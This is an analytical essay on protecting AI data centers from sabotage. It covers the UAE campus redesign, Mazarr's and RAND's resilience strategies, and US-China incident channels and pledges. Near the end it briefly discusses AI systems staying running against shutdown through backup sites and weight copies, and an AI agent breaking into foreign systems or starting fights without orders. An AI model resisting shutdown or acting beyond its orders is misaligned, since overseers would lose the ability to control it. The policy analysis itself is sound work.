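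A rival can also treat the protection as evidence of the owner's intentions. Suppose a government puts the chance of being overtaken at 40 percent, with the same losses as in the earlier sabotage examples: 100 from being overtaken and 30 from attacking. If hardening cuts the success rate of sabotage from 90 percent to 50 percent, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of being overtaken is above 60 percent, up from 33 percent. At its original estimate, the government should hold back. But the hardening may change that estimate. If 90 percent of owners seeking dominance would harden their sites and only 30 percent of other owners would, the estimate should rise to 67 percent, and the government attacks. If 80 percent of other owners would harden theirs, the estimate should rise only to 43 percent, and the government waits.

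Protecting a data center is less alarming to a rival when ordinary owners have good reasons to do it. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers gave owners a reason to defend against cheap drones, so interceptors that can stop such drones are now weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence. A bunker that could survive a major power's missiles would be much stronger evidence, because few commercial owners would pay for one.

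A country could try to make its purpose clearer by protecting some of its AI and leaving the rest exposed. It might put the trained models that run its armed forces, hospitals and power grid in small hardened sites, and keep its largest training sites above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues note that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much more complex than cooling a smaller one, which favors this arrangement. But in an intelligence recursion, trained models would do the research, so a large enough protected site could host the recursion itself. The two countries would have to agree on a size limit for protected sites and find a way to verify it.

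Hiding a site makes it harder to verify than hardening it does. Carter's plan to move MX missiles among shelters included openings that would let Soviet satellites count the missiles without learning where they were. Keeping a data center secret hides both its existence and its purpose, so a rival who discovers it has good reason to suspect the worst.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data center's code and commands and report only whether the owner was building a destabilizing new model, so no foreign inspector would learn trade secrets. They call the idea speculative. The owner would need to be sure that the AI leaked nothing, and the rival would need to be sure that the owner had not tampered with it.

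### Burying data centers and building them far from cities

Building data centers underground is slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction can take three to five times as long as for a standard data center, so a two-year project would take six to ten. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars, some of which the owner would otherwise spend on chips. They also warn that a project could hardly expand an underground site to hold ten times as many chips. They report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in four years, so the site might be too small before it is finished. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the computers or sabotage the site during construction.

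These estimates, which come from people who want data centers to stay vulnerable, concern the very largest sites. Companies already run smaller data centers in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a formal understanding would help because even rumors of a fortified project could frighten a rival. A ban may otherwise seem unnecessary if burying a frontier project is as unattractive as they say.

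Computer security would be much harder to limit by treaty. Measures that keep out thieves also help keep out saboteurs, and the same paper recommends that companies protect model weights from terrorists. Security good enough to stop criminals but not a leading intelligence service could meet both aims. But companies could not advertise that standard to their customers, and no government would want its own AI industry to stop there.

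They also recommend remote sites, citing the superpowers' practice of placing missile silos and command centers far from large cities. Distance would protect civilians better from strikes on data centers than from strikes on silos, because a conventional strike would not send fallout hundreds of miles downwind. But an attack that kills fewer people is also easier to order. Suppose moving a data center out of a city cuts the attacker's expected loss from attacking from 60 to 30, because the victim would have less reason to start a war. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the attacker's threshold falls from 67 percent to 33 percent. Remote siting is still worthwhile if an attack is likely anyway, but it would save fewer lives if it made attacks more common.

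### The redesigned campus in the UAE

The largest known redesign is of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, one of the biggest such projects outside the United States. The original plan covered ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to four people familiar with the matter.

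The first phase, Stargate UAE, would go ahead at its original site with some added protection. Officials were considering underground buildings for later phases, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. The new design also includes drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

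Dispersing data centers makes each one a less valuable target, which is what the Scowcroft commission wanted to achieve with single-warhead missiles. If capacity is split equally among five sites, destroying one removes a fifth of it, whereas one successful attack on a single campus might stop everything. Dispersal protects less against cyberattacks, because sites that run the same software may share the same flaw. Splitting a large training run among distant sites also slows it down unless the links are very fast, so dispersal suits everyday services better than frontier training.

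Stargate UAE shows that building away from the city center is not enough. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public before then.

Iranian commentators treated the redesign as a victory. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented it as proof that American air defenses could not protect the project, and predicted heavy extra costs for energy, security and cooling. Reuters had described several of the changes as under consideration, but the newspaper reported them as settled. Its reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to a fortified American project, because Iran was not worried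 that the UAE would reach superintelligence first.

Companies can also spread their data centers across countries. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that analysts expected businesses to store data in more places, which would benefit Europe, and that the UAE might look abroad for data center sites. An adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but international investors were split, and some preferred to wait.

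### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr wants governments to encourage this kind of protection. His alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The table lists his measures and adds a difficulty with each.

| Element | What the United States would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint and reassurance | Exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI progress, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities | Either country could break its promise secretly |
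| Intelligence and awareness | Learn as much as possible about AI in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to detect accidents and misuse and to trace attacks | China could hide its projects |
| Investment | Spend enough on developing and using AI to avoid falling decisively behind | If both countries do this, the race continues |
| Resilience | Hide, disperse, harden and duplicate AI sites, defend them actively, and prepare society to keep working through disruption | Outsiders would find a dangerous project harder to stop |

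The second and fourth elements conflict if both countries adopt them, because each would be hiding its own data centers while trying to find the other's. The United States might do better to harden and duplicate sites that China already knows about.

Mazarr compares resilience to the secure second strike, which in his view kept the nuclear peace. He wants the United States to be able to retaliate with many different tools, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. But missiles and cyber units outside the AI companies would survive a maiming attack anyway. Hardening data centers therefore adds less to American retaliation than hardening silos did, and its main benefit is to make an attack less effective.

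The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that progress will be gradual and uneven, so that protecting a data center gives no country a sudden way to dominate the rest. If recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within months, the same protection would shelter that work. Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for abrupt changes, because promises and good intelligence-gathering would reduce panic. These measures would help if a rival mistook steady progress for a leap, but much less if the leap were real.

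Loss of control is a problem for any strategy based on resilience. Backup power, duplicate sites and spare copies of the weights keep an AI system running through an attack, and could also keep it running when people wanted to shut it down. Mazarr includes work on controlling AI in his program, but a rival would have to trust that it had succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to be able to stop each other's projects partly because of the risk of losing control, and they mention jointly controlled off-switches. A joint off-switch would let an owner protect a data center against missiles while keeping it possible to shut down, but each country would worry that the other might use the switch to win the race.

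### AGI Rideout

A nuclear force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and retaliate later, so leaders do not have to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026. They think the main danger is an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

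Frelinger and Mueller's strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options open as it can, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It therefore depends less than Mazarr's on gradual progress. The United States could also carry out both measures without a promise from China.

Their second measure is riskier. If China developed swarms of autonomous drones, American defenses against them might reassure everyone. But a defense against AI-guided missiles might also stop some nuclear ones, which would raise Kent and Thaler's worry about nationwide missile defenses. Riding out an attack also takes time. If China's AI systems made a decade of military progress in a year, American engineers would need similar systems to keep up, so the United States would be racing to develop AI again.

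According to another RAND analysis, the ability to manage damaging AI incidents may become a source of national advantage as such incidents become more common. That gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience. If many countries protected their AI for that reason, protection would reveal less about any one country's ambitions.

### Pledges and incident channels

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered. A similar agreement on AI would give owners a reason to declare their data centers, since undeclared ones would have no protection. It would also have to cover cyberattacks and sabotage by insiders, which are much harder to trace than bombs. The rivals would then have to decide whether ordinary espionage broke the agreement.

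The United States and China have taken smaller steps. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China announced the same two steps but called the technology AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

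The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The channel would be most useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign system without orders, because its owner could quickly admit the mistake and help stop the agent. It would be less useful after a suspicious training failure, since a rival government would deny responsibility whether or not it had caused the failure.

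Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which described Xi's position more generally as keeping AI "under human control." TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The agreement might reduce the risk that an AI system starts a fight on its own, but it would not stop either president from ordering an attack on a data center.

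None of these announced terms includes a promise to leave the other country's AI projects alone. A wider treaty looks unlikely, since Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A mutual promise not to attack would be easier to reconcile with that position, because both countries could still develop AI as fast as they liked.
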